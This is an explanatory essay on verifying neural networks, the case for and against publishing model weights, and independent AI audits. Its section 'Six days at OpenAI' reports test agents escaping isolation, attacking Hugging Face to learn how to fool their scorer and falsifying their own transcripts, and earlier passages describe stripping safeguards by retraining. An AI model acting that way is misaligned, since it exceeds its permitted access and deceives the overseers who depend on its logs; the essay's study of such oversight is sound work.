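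Checking a network is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. If one of the puzzle's rules is "*p* or *q* or not *r*", the node max(0, *r* − *p* − *q*) outputs 1 when the inputs break the rule and 0 otherwise. A network with one such node for each rule can count the broken rules, and a few more nodes can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The count can be zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is an NP-complete problem. VNN-COMP uses networks like this to test the tools because the organisers know in advance which puzzles have solutions.

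A stronger result exists for transformers, the design behind most large language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position at a time. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the problem's size. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for these problems, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

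The reason is that a small transformer can count extremely high. One whose size grows in step with *N* can count to 2^(2^*N*), which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for *N* = 6. It may therefore reject every input except some that are extremely long. No user will type an input that long, and real services limit the length of a prompt. The theorem covers inputs of any length, so it doesn't settle how hard the question is for a chatbot with a fixed limit.

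### Do the theorems rule out provably safe AI?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses these results to argue that nobody can generally guarantee that an AI system will meet a given target in open-ended use. He acknowledges that the results describe the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. But he considers the worst case the right one to look at, because a guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

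This argument confuses rare inputs with rare networks. A guarantee about one network must cover its rare inputs, and the proof that *y* ≤ 1 covers all of them. The complexity results are about rare networks that would defeat a general-purpose checker. Developers need a proof only for the network they intend to release, and they can choose a design that makes the proof easier. Nobody knows whether they could do this for a capable language model, and the complexity results don't settle the question.

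*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. But it uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

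The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose "safe" means always giving an answer and never answering 2. At each update, a system changes its 0s to 1s, its 1s to 0s and its 5s to 2s. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it would make a system that answers 5 unsafe. But a system that starts by always answering 0 will alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never answer 2. A real self-improving AI would be much harder to reason about, but that difficulty doesn't show that a proof is impossible.

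Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any checker that finishes in finite time can inspect only part of a system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave in the part the checker missed. This is a good objection to testing, but it doesn't apply to interval bounds, which cover infinitely many values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ without trying any of them. He concedes that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will go wrong.

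### Building from parts already proved

One response to the impossibility results is to build systems that can be verified, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Their main example is halting. Each network layer finishes after a fixed number of steps, so a stack of layers does too.

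An agent that calls the network in a loop can break this guarantee, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the loop to stop. Once the system is certain to stop, a "judge" program can check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. The system's final outputs then pass the judge's check by construction, without anyone having to understand the network.

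Halting is a convenient choice of property because it usually still holds when programs are combined, while some other properties don't. Suppose a bank proves that its loan program never lends more than four times an applicant's income. If another program calls it twice for the same person, the bank may lend eight times their income, although every part works as proved. The designers would need a new proof for the combined system.

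The judge is a bigger gap. Melo and colleagues assume someone can supply it and admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is trivial to write, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful answer from a chatbot. A judge that rejected every answer would be perfectly safe but would make the chatbot useless.

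### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a world model, which predicts how the AI's actions will affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are unacceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. In the world model, at most 10 units of water flow in each hour, and fully open gates release 12. The specification requires that the reservoir never hold more than 100 units. Every hour the AI reads the level and sets the gates, and the verifier proves that the AI opens them fully whenever the reading is above 85. After a reading of 85 or less, the water can rise by at most 10 before the next reading, so it reaches at most 95. After a higher reading, it falls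 by at least 2 over the next hour. So if the reservoir starts at 85 or below, it never goes above 95.

The verifier doesn't need to predict what the AI will do at lower levels, so Yampolskiy's argument about predicting a superintelligence doesn't rule out such a proof. Current tools can attempt proofs of roughly this kind. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, they try to prove that small networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters keep a controlled system safe for every starting state in a given range. If the inflow is uncertain, the world model can give probabilities, and the proof then gives an upper limit on the chance of a flood.

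Großmann objects that such a guarantee depends on the world model and the specification, and that an accurate enough world model is a lot to assume in an open, changing environment. Goertzel had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's proposed proof. In the example, a storm might bring in 20 units an hour, or a fallen tree might jam a gate. The specification may also be incomplete, so that the AI can flood the campsite downstream and still comply because the specification doesn't mention it.

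Engineers can deal with much of this at a reservoir by studying rainfall records, leaving a safety margin and adding the campsite to the specification. The problem is much harder for a general assistant because its world model would have to predict what millions of people will do with its answers. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work may be harmless today, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction could emerge later, and the same help would then be dangerous. No specification written today could name that pathogen. The programme therefore looks much more promising for machines with a limited job than for the general-purpose systems that worry people most.

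### When an AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of skilled labour. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, though seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

AI systems that write formal proofs could greatly reduce the effort this work takes. Reviewers don't have to trust the AI, because a proof assistant such as Lean uses a small program to check every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Developers could then prove properties of much more of the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files an agent may open. They could also replace some learned components with conventional code that comes with a proof.

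For the network itself, an AI might find shortcuts, like the straight lines that made the inputs cancel, where a simpler tool would check case by case. But a shortcut may not exist. Most computer scientists expect that some true statements about ReLU networks have no proof of manageable length, even for an AI.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, people also have to decide what to prove. An AI could easily prove the bank's defence, that its program never takes race as an input, but the proof wouldn't help the rejected applicants. Someone still has to read the proved statement and check whether it rules out the harm they are worried about.

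## Publishing models for anyone to review

In 2008 Hibbard proposed publishing the designs of advanced AI so that anyone could study them. His main reason was the risk of corruption. People often let experts act for them, as citizens do with officials and shareholders with managers, and these agents may serve themselves instead. The usual defence is to let the people they represent see their decisions. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the executives and officials who controlled its funding, would be acting for all of humanity whether or not they wanted to. Some might not feel any such duty, and those who did would face intense temptation. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents and to demand transparency, including an open-source design.

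He also expected more readers to find more errors, though the Heartbleed bug went unnoticed in public code for two years, which shows that publication doesn't guarantee careful readers. He thought openness would set a cooperative tone for the coming political fight over AI, because the public would know that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. His evidence was his own experience, which he admits is anecdotal. In 1989 he released Vis5D, by his account the first open-source system for 3-D visualisation. The mailing lists for his systems never had a flame war, whereas a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. But visualisation software gives people much less to fight over than a superhuman AI would.

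Hibbard recognized that malicious or incompetent people might use a published design to build harmful AIs. He argued that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the good AIs should then stop the harmful ones. He expected there to be time for this because progress up to human level would be gradual, and even then an AI might need to learn from the world for years or decades before its intelligence grew explosively. He also expected democratic governments to win an open race because they would have access to more technology than anyone else.

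He rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, whose details governments have arguably been right to keep secret. Those weapons are useful only for killing, so the elites who hold the secrets lose by using them. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power, so he considered secrecy about AI the greater danger.

### The 2016 petition

Eight years later Hibbard joined Ben Goertzel and three others in a petition for transparent AI. Their article behind the petition, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for transparency about both how AI works and what people use it for. A published design doesn't reveal that a company is using it to sway voters, and people who want to supervise their agents need to know about such uses at least as much as they need the code.

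The article compared AI to Linux, the open-source operating system whose community finds and repairs vulnerabilities. It also predicted that transparency would help people resist hidden persuasion, and that the public could step in if a group falling behind in the race to build AI started taking risks to catch up.

In the essay *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander worried about what a "Dr. Evil" or a careless "Dr. Amoral" would do with a published design. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that human-level AI would at first need computing resources that only a few institutions have. He argued that a secret project on that scale would be hard to hide, and that governments with strong public support could find and stop it. He also asked how anyone could know that "Dr. Good" really was good, citing Volkswagen, which used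 trade secrecy to hide that its emissions software did not do what the company claimed.

The Volkswagen example supports his case less well than he suggests, because researchers exposed the problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, without needing the software. The argument about computing resources has a bigger flaw. It assumes that Dr. Evil has to train the AI himself. If Dr. Evil can download finished weights, he skips the training, which is hard to hide, and only has to run the model, which takes far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less.

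### What the companies chose

Meta once made an argument similar to Hibbard's. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI should be safer than the alternatives because many people could scrutinise it, and the company published the weights of its Llama models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. In April 2026 Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, only as a service. In August it published weights again, for another model, Muse Glimmer.

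Other companies also publish the weights of some models but not others. According to Epoch AI's model data, Google released the weights of Gemma 4 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released those of Qwen3-235B but offers the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

The reasons for publishing models have also broadened. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list outside scrutiny as one of several benefits. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. In their account, open weights also let poorer researchers build on other people's work, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers, and prevent a few companies and countries from controlling the technology. A developer can therefore have good reasons to publish a model even if nobody reviews it.

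### Openness and the race to build AI

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness, which Hibbard treated as one. A developer can share its source code, science, data, safety techniques, systems' capabilities or its goals, and can share some without the others. Bostrom expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, since free software lets more people use the latest techniques. He worries most about what happens when several developers are close to building superintelligence.

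If the leading AI project is twelve months ahead, it can use a safety method that delays it by six months and still finish first. If sharing its code and science has cut the lead to three months, using the same method would put it behind. Openness about safety techniques and goals does less to help rivals catch up, and Bostrom thinks it is plausibly good for both present and future generations. He favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

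The petition had predicted that transparency would restrain a race among developers. Publishing what they are doing could have that effect, even though publishing how to do it could speed the race up. A developer could publish its plans and keep its designs secret, but then the designs would not get the crowd of reviewers that Hibbard wanted.

### Releases that nobody can take back

In April 2025 outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August. If testers found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't remove the copies people already had, and people were downloading the model over 3 million times a month.

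Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. They can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers have tried to make refusals survive further training, but Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when other researchers test them. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a more capable team can remove the safeguards once and share the result. Training a model on harmless data can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

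A review of an open-weight model has limited value because it covers only the original model. People have made thousands of modified versions of such models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The case against release is mainly about misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

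### Measuring the added risk

A model can be dangerous without its release adding much danger, if people can already do the same harm by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added danger "marginal risk". Their method for assessing it has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For scam emails, they might go like this:

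1. Specify the threat: criminals use a released model to write emails that trick people out of money.
2. Work out the risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails, or get a closed chatbot to help.
3. Look at existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments.
4. Find evidence of how much a released model adds, for example by comparing how many people its emails fool.
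5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps under different assumptions.

The method can miss a gradual rise in risk when developers apply it one release at a time, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when they assess the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

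The comparison also includes closed models, so it matters how far ahead of open ones they are. Epoch AI estimates the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own cybersecurity tests.

| Measure | Period | How far open-weight models trailed closed ones |
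|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four months in 2026 correspond to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table shows no clear trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow, but Epoch's later estimate, which used different tests and a newer model, is near the top of AISI's range.

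The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly and make them look worse. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Epoch's index is also incomplete because the standard tests give every model the same simple software, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

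Hibbard's answer to malicious users was for benign developers to stay ahead. The gap now gives those developers a lead of some months over anyone who depends on downloaded weights, but only because the leading companies don't publish their best models. Defenders with access to those models can use the time to find and fix flaws. AISI warns that a narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

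Attackers may exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, even when defenders have already written it. The Firefox browser is open source, so its developers publish each security fix where attackers can read it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be better at writing such attacks, but its provider can refuse the request or close the account.

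### A bug in power-grid models

A good recent example of open review comes from electricity grids. Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading the lines. Researchers train neural networks to approximate this calculation quickly. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested such networks without needing to know the right answers. They described the same grid in two ways and checked whether the network gave the same answer to both. For example, listing the power lines in a different order doesn't change the grid, so it shouldn't change the answer.

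Peng and Nair devised 13 such changes and tried them on 17 configurations. Two were trained models with published weights. The other 15 were untrained networks with random weights, which they used to look for inconsistencies in the designs themselves. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests, and at least four even when the researchers allowed a thousand times more error.

They then looked for the cause in one of the trained models, GridSFM-Open. Its software numbers power lines and transformers in a single sequence. When it reaches the transformers, it should skip ahead by the number of lines, but it instead skips ahead by the number of lists it has joined together. They also found three questionable choices in how the software prepares its data, such as selecting reference points partly by their position in the file.

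Peng and Nair tested how much the prepared data mattered by renumbering a grid and then replacing parts of the renumbered data with the matching parts from the original, the same idea as activation patching. Replacing one set of features reduced the discrepancy only from 30.48 to 30.47 on their scale. When they also replaced the table that records which lines form loops, the discrepancy fell to 0.00005, but nobody has yet tested a repaired model.

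Peng and Nair write that their findings, "including the defects, depend on that openness". The indexing bug was in human-written code, where reading the source works best. But Peng and Nair couldn't have learned from the code alone whether training made up for the design's faults. With the weights, they found that it hadn't, because the trained GridSFM-Open was more inconsistent than the same network with random weights in 55 of 60 comparisons.

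### Reviews of open-weight language models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading American models at offensive cybersecurity but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

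That is useful for the public to know, and the institutes could have got the weights without asking Moonshot. But reviewers can also test what a model can do and what it refuses through a service, without the weights, and AISI tests closed models too. Open weights help more when reviewers want to look inside a model or retrain it. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a habit of claiming to have run code. Nobody had planted that habit for researchers to find. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time.

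It is much harder to find out how many people do such work. Casper and colleagues give download figures, but someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b to summarise emails counts the same as someone who audits it. The teams behind the detailed audits are small. Peng and Nair had no funding for their work, and two people audited X's 615,000 lines of recommender code.

Peng and Nair could test only two trained models because no others of the right kind came with both suitable weights and a working way to run them. Reviewers of large language models often lack the hardware to run them. The weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so a reviewer would need at least ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. Tse and colleagues expect such costs to restrict misuse of the largest models mostly to well-resourced attackers, but the same costs keep out most volunteer reviewers.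 According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers also put up legal or technical barriers to good-faith safety testing.

A single capable team may be enough to find a flaw on everyone's behalf. But the fix protects only the users who install it, and anyone can keep using a copy without safeguards.

### Does "open source" include the data?

Even well-equipped reviewers usually lack the training data. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the weights and the code, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must say where others can obtain any data that is public or for sale. They may withhold data they can't legally share, such as medical records.

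The Open Source Initiative argued that requiring developers to publish all their training data would rule out open-source AI in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids publishing it. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that people can't fully study or change a system without its training data, so a system isn't open source if its developer withholds that data. Meta also objected to the Initiative's definition, which excluded Llama because the model's licence restricts how people may use it. The company said that no single definition of open-source AI exists.

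For review, the critics have the better argument, because a substantially equivalent model is still a different model. Suppose the bank in the mortgage case described its loan records but kept them private. A reviewer could train a similar model on another bank's records, and that model might treat Ann fairly. The reviewer would learn nothing from it about why the first bank's model turned her down.

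Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to measure what a model does and compare it with others, but that explaining its behaviour from its internal workings sometimes also requires the training data or code. Without the data, reviewers can't search for the few hundred documents that might have planted a backdoor, or replay the training as they can with Open-1B. They also can't check directly whether the training data included the test questions. The Initiative's point about privacy still holds, though, because the bank could not reasonably publish its applicants' finances.

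### What developers should do before release

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about safety for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. For six families, developers reported removing unsafe material from the training data. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after malicious retraining. No developer reported training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or making modified copies traceable. The developers may have done more than they reported.

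Casper and colleagues use the same five measures to group 16 open problems they want researchers to solve. Removing dangerous material before training looks the most promising, because a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. In one experiment, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole areas of technical knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. Casper and colleagues urge developers to publish their methods and test results along with the weights, so that others can find out which safeguards work.

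Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own model before release, by retraining it as a malicious user would, and compare the result with what is already available. They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues accept less risk from open models than from closed ones, because once the weights are out the developer can't monitor users or block their requests.

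Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a real change for the company, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the models with no reported safeguards in Casper and colleagues' survey. But Z.AI also helped write the framework that presents the release as an example. Epoch AI's report on the Firefox attacks came out about two months after the release.

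The report doesn't prove that Z.AI was wrong to publish, since that depends on what attackers could already do with other models. The framework wouldn't settle the question either, because it relies on an overall judgement rather than a numerical limit, so two careful reviewers could put GLM-5.3 in different zones. If Z.AI decided now that the model belonged in the red zone, the company could no longer withdraw it. It would have to rely on others, such as the sites that host copies and the defenders who would need to repair their software faster.

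## Independent review without public release

An AI developer can have a model reviewed without making its weights and data public, much as a bank can let an auditor read applicants' private finances in its own offices. The developer shows the weights and data to chosen reviewers, who promise confidentiality but can publish their conclusions. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still withdraw the model. Outsiders can't repeat the review, so they have to judge it by what the reviewers saw and who set the terms.

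### What each kind of access is good for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) adds two kinds of access to the familiar black-box and white-box ones. Grey-box access gives reviewers some of the model's internal values, and "outside-the-box" access gives them surrounding material that helps explain the model.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it could help to check about the bank's model |
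|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any inputs the reviewer sends | Whether equally qualified applicants get the same decision |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each answer | Whether a refusal was a close call |
| White-box | The weights and all internal values, with freedom to change them or retrain the model | Whether the refusal depends on the address |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Whether the bank knew about the problem before it used the model |

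Much of the argument for white-box access is about finding rare failures. A reviewer searching for an input that makes a network fail wants to know how the output shifts when each part of the input changes slightly. With the weights, a single backward pass through the network computes all of these effects. With queries alone, the reviewer may have to change one value at a time, which for a small photograph means about 150,000 queries per step of the search. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were found through a white-box search on an openly released model.

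They also argue that white-box access can support claims that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Questioning it can rule out flattery only in the conversations tested. If nobody could tell from the chatbot's internal values whether a user seemed conservative or liberal, it could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit. A probe's failure to find this information in those values would therefore be better evidence than more conversations, although the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

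Outside-the-box access saves reviewers time and lets them answer different questions. A reviewer who knows which tests the developer ran can run others, and one who has the developer's retraining code may avoid spending weeks setting up their own.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for an informative audit, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* doesn't claim that they are useless. Queries show what the system itself does, work for any design, and carry less risk of leaking the weights.

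### Auditing a medical model by queries alone

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) suggests that queries are enough to review some models. Liu and Yang simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die within a month. In some networks, they planted a relationship that no one could infer from medical knowledge, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value passes 6.

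Another network learned from faulty death records. Hospitals may not record a death when the family takes the dying patient home. Liu and Yang imitated this error for women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk of death. It would typically estimate about 17% where a network trained on accurate records would have estimated 50%.

Liu and Yang then asked GPT-6 Astra to audit the networks under three conditions:

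1. It had the weights in its prompt and no tools.
2. It had a calculator, a tool that ran its code, with the weights loaded.
3. It had the same calculator, but could get only the network's predictions.

Without the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. Astra also found the women farmers in all six runs with the calculator, three with the weights and three without.

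Three runs per condition is very few, since a method that works 40% of the time would succeed in all three about 6% of the time. A simple search program also found the affected group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 and its designers knew what kind of group to look for. Astra's performance also depended on the instructions. Without the calculator, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks until Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

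Liu and Yang conclude that an audit like theirs wouldn't require a vendor to disclose its weights. Their conclusion is convincing for a small, smooth network with 20 labelled inputs, when the auditor can run it on thousands of invented patients and get exact numbers back. K2-Horizon's largest model has about ten million times as many weights as their largest network. It also has no short list of inputs to vary, and it may recognise a test. But the best tools in AuditBench's search for hidden behaviours didn't need the weights either, so Casper and colleagues may have expected too much of white-box tools, at least for now.

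The study doesn't weaken the case for outside-the-box access. Liu and Yang knew that deaths were missing because they had arranged it. An auditor at a real hospital would see only that the network predicts fewer deaths among older women farmers, and that prediction might be correct. To find out, the auditor would have to ask someone how the hospital records deaths.

### How a review runs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors for the companies that build the most capable models. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because testing one model is not enough to vouch for the company.

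The access agreement then specifies what the auditors may examine, how they must protect it, and who settles disputes. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers it monitors. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company runs them on the real one. Whatever the arrangement, Brundage and colleagues say the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them.

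The auditors then gather evidence. The more they have to take the company's word, the less they can conclude, and Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance on this basis. They call their own cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main sources of evidence | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; company practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
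| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All weights and training data, and the right to examine any decision | Deception that also corrupts the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

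They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and say the leading developers should reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and guessed that if investment began soon, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

The company can correct factual errors in the draft report. The public may then get a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. The report should list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changes significantly, the conclusions lapse until someone checks them again.

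### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and, unusually, the terms they worked under.

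The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents were thinking, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added the last question, whether the benchmark itself had contributed, and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

The researchers received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI staff. They also wanted the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method could easily miss agents that had communicated with the attackers without attacking. METR pointed this out, and OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

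To see what was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Other auditors could use the same check, because a company that wanted to hide something would have to remove it from both the messages and the transcripts.

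#### What they found

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that this was outside their task. One agent considered the attack malicious and refused to take part, but the others rarely stopped because of such concerns.

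Agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some false entries. All the successful falsifications METR found were small experiments, but METR can't completely rule out a larger one that left no trace. This is a problem for anyone auditing an AI system through its logs.

#### What they could not establish

The researchers couldn't question the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, and what happened after 13 July, when they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood didn't check whether OpenAI's training contributed to the behaviour, though OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that it may have done so inadvertently, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning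 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and its summaries could be too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make the deception clear. METR saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

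#### Who controlled the report

METR and Redwood were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report had over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top of the report that, apart from this limit and any removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

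OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which METR hadn't seen in advance and didn't verify. The report says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, and that METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. A hurried reader might think all three had endorsed the whole report.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR had itself argued for something broader than the July agreement, which did not cover training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed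 that companies log such incidents. For the most serious ones, it proposed that independent researchers find out how the agents' motives arose from training, or at least review the company's investigation.

It is still a good example of what private access can achieve. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the agents' reasoning from public information. The prototype was not available to the public, so testing OpenAI's products wouldn't have helped either.

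### What laws and pledges provide

Illinois has the first American law that requires audits of this kind. Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the law sets standards for auditors' expertise and freedom from financial conflicts. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about the cost of a level 2 audit.

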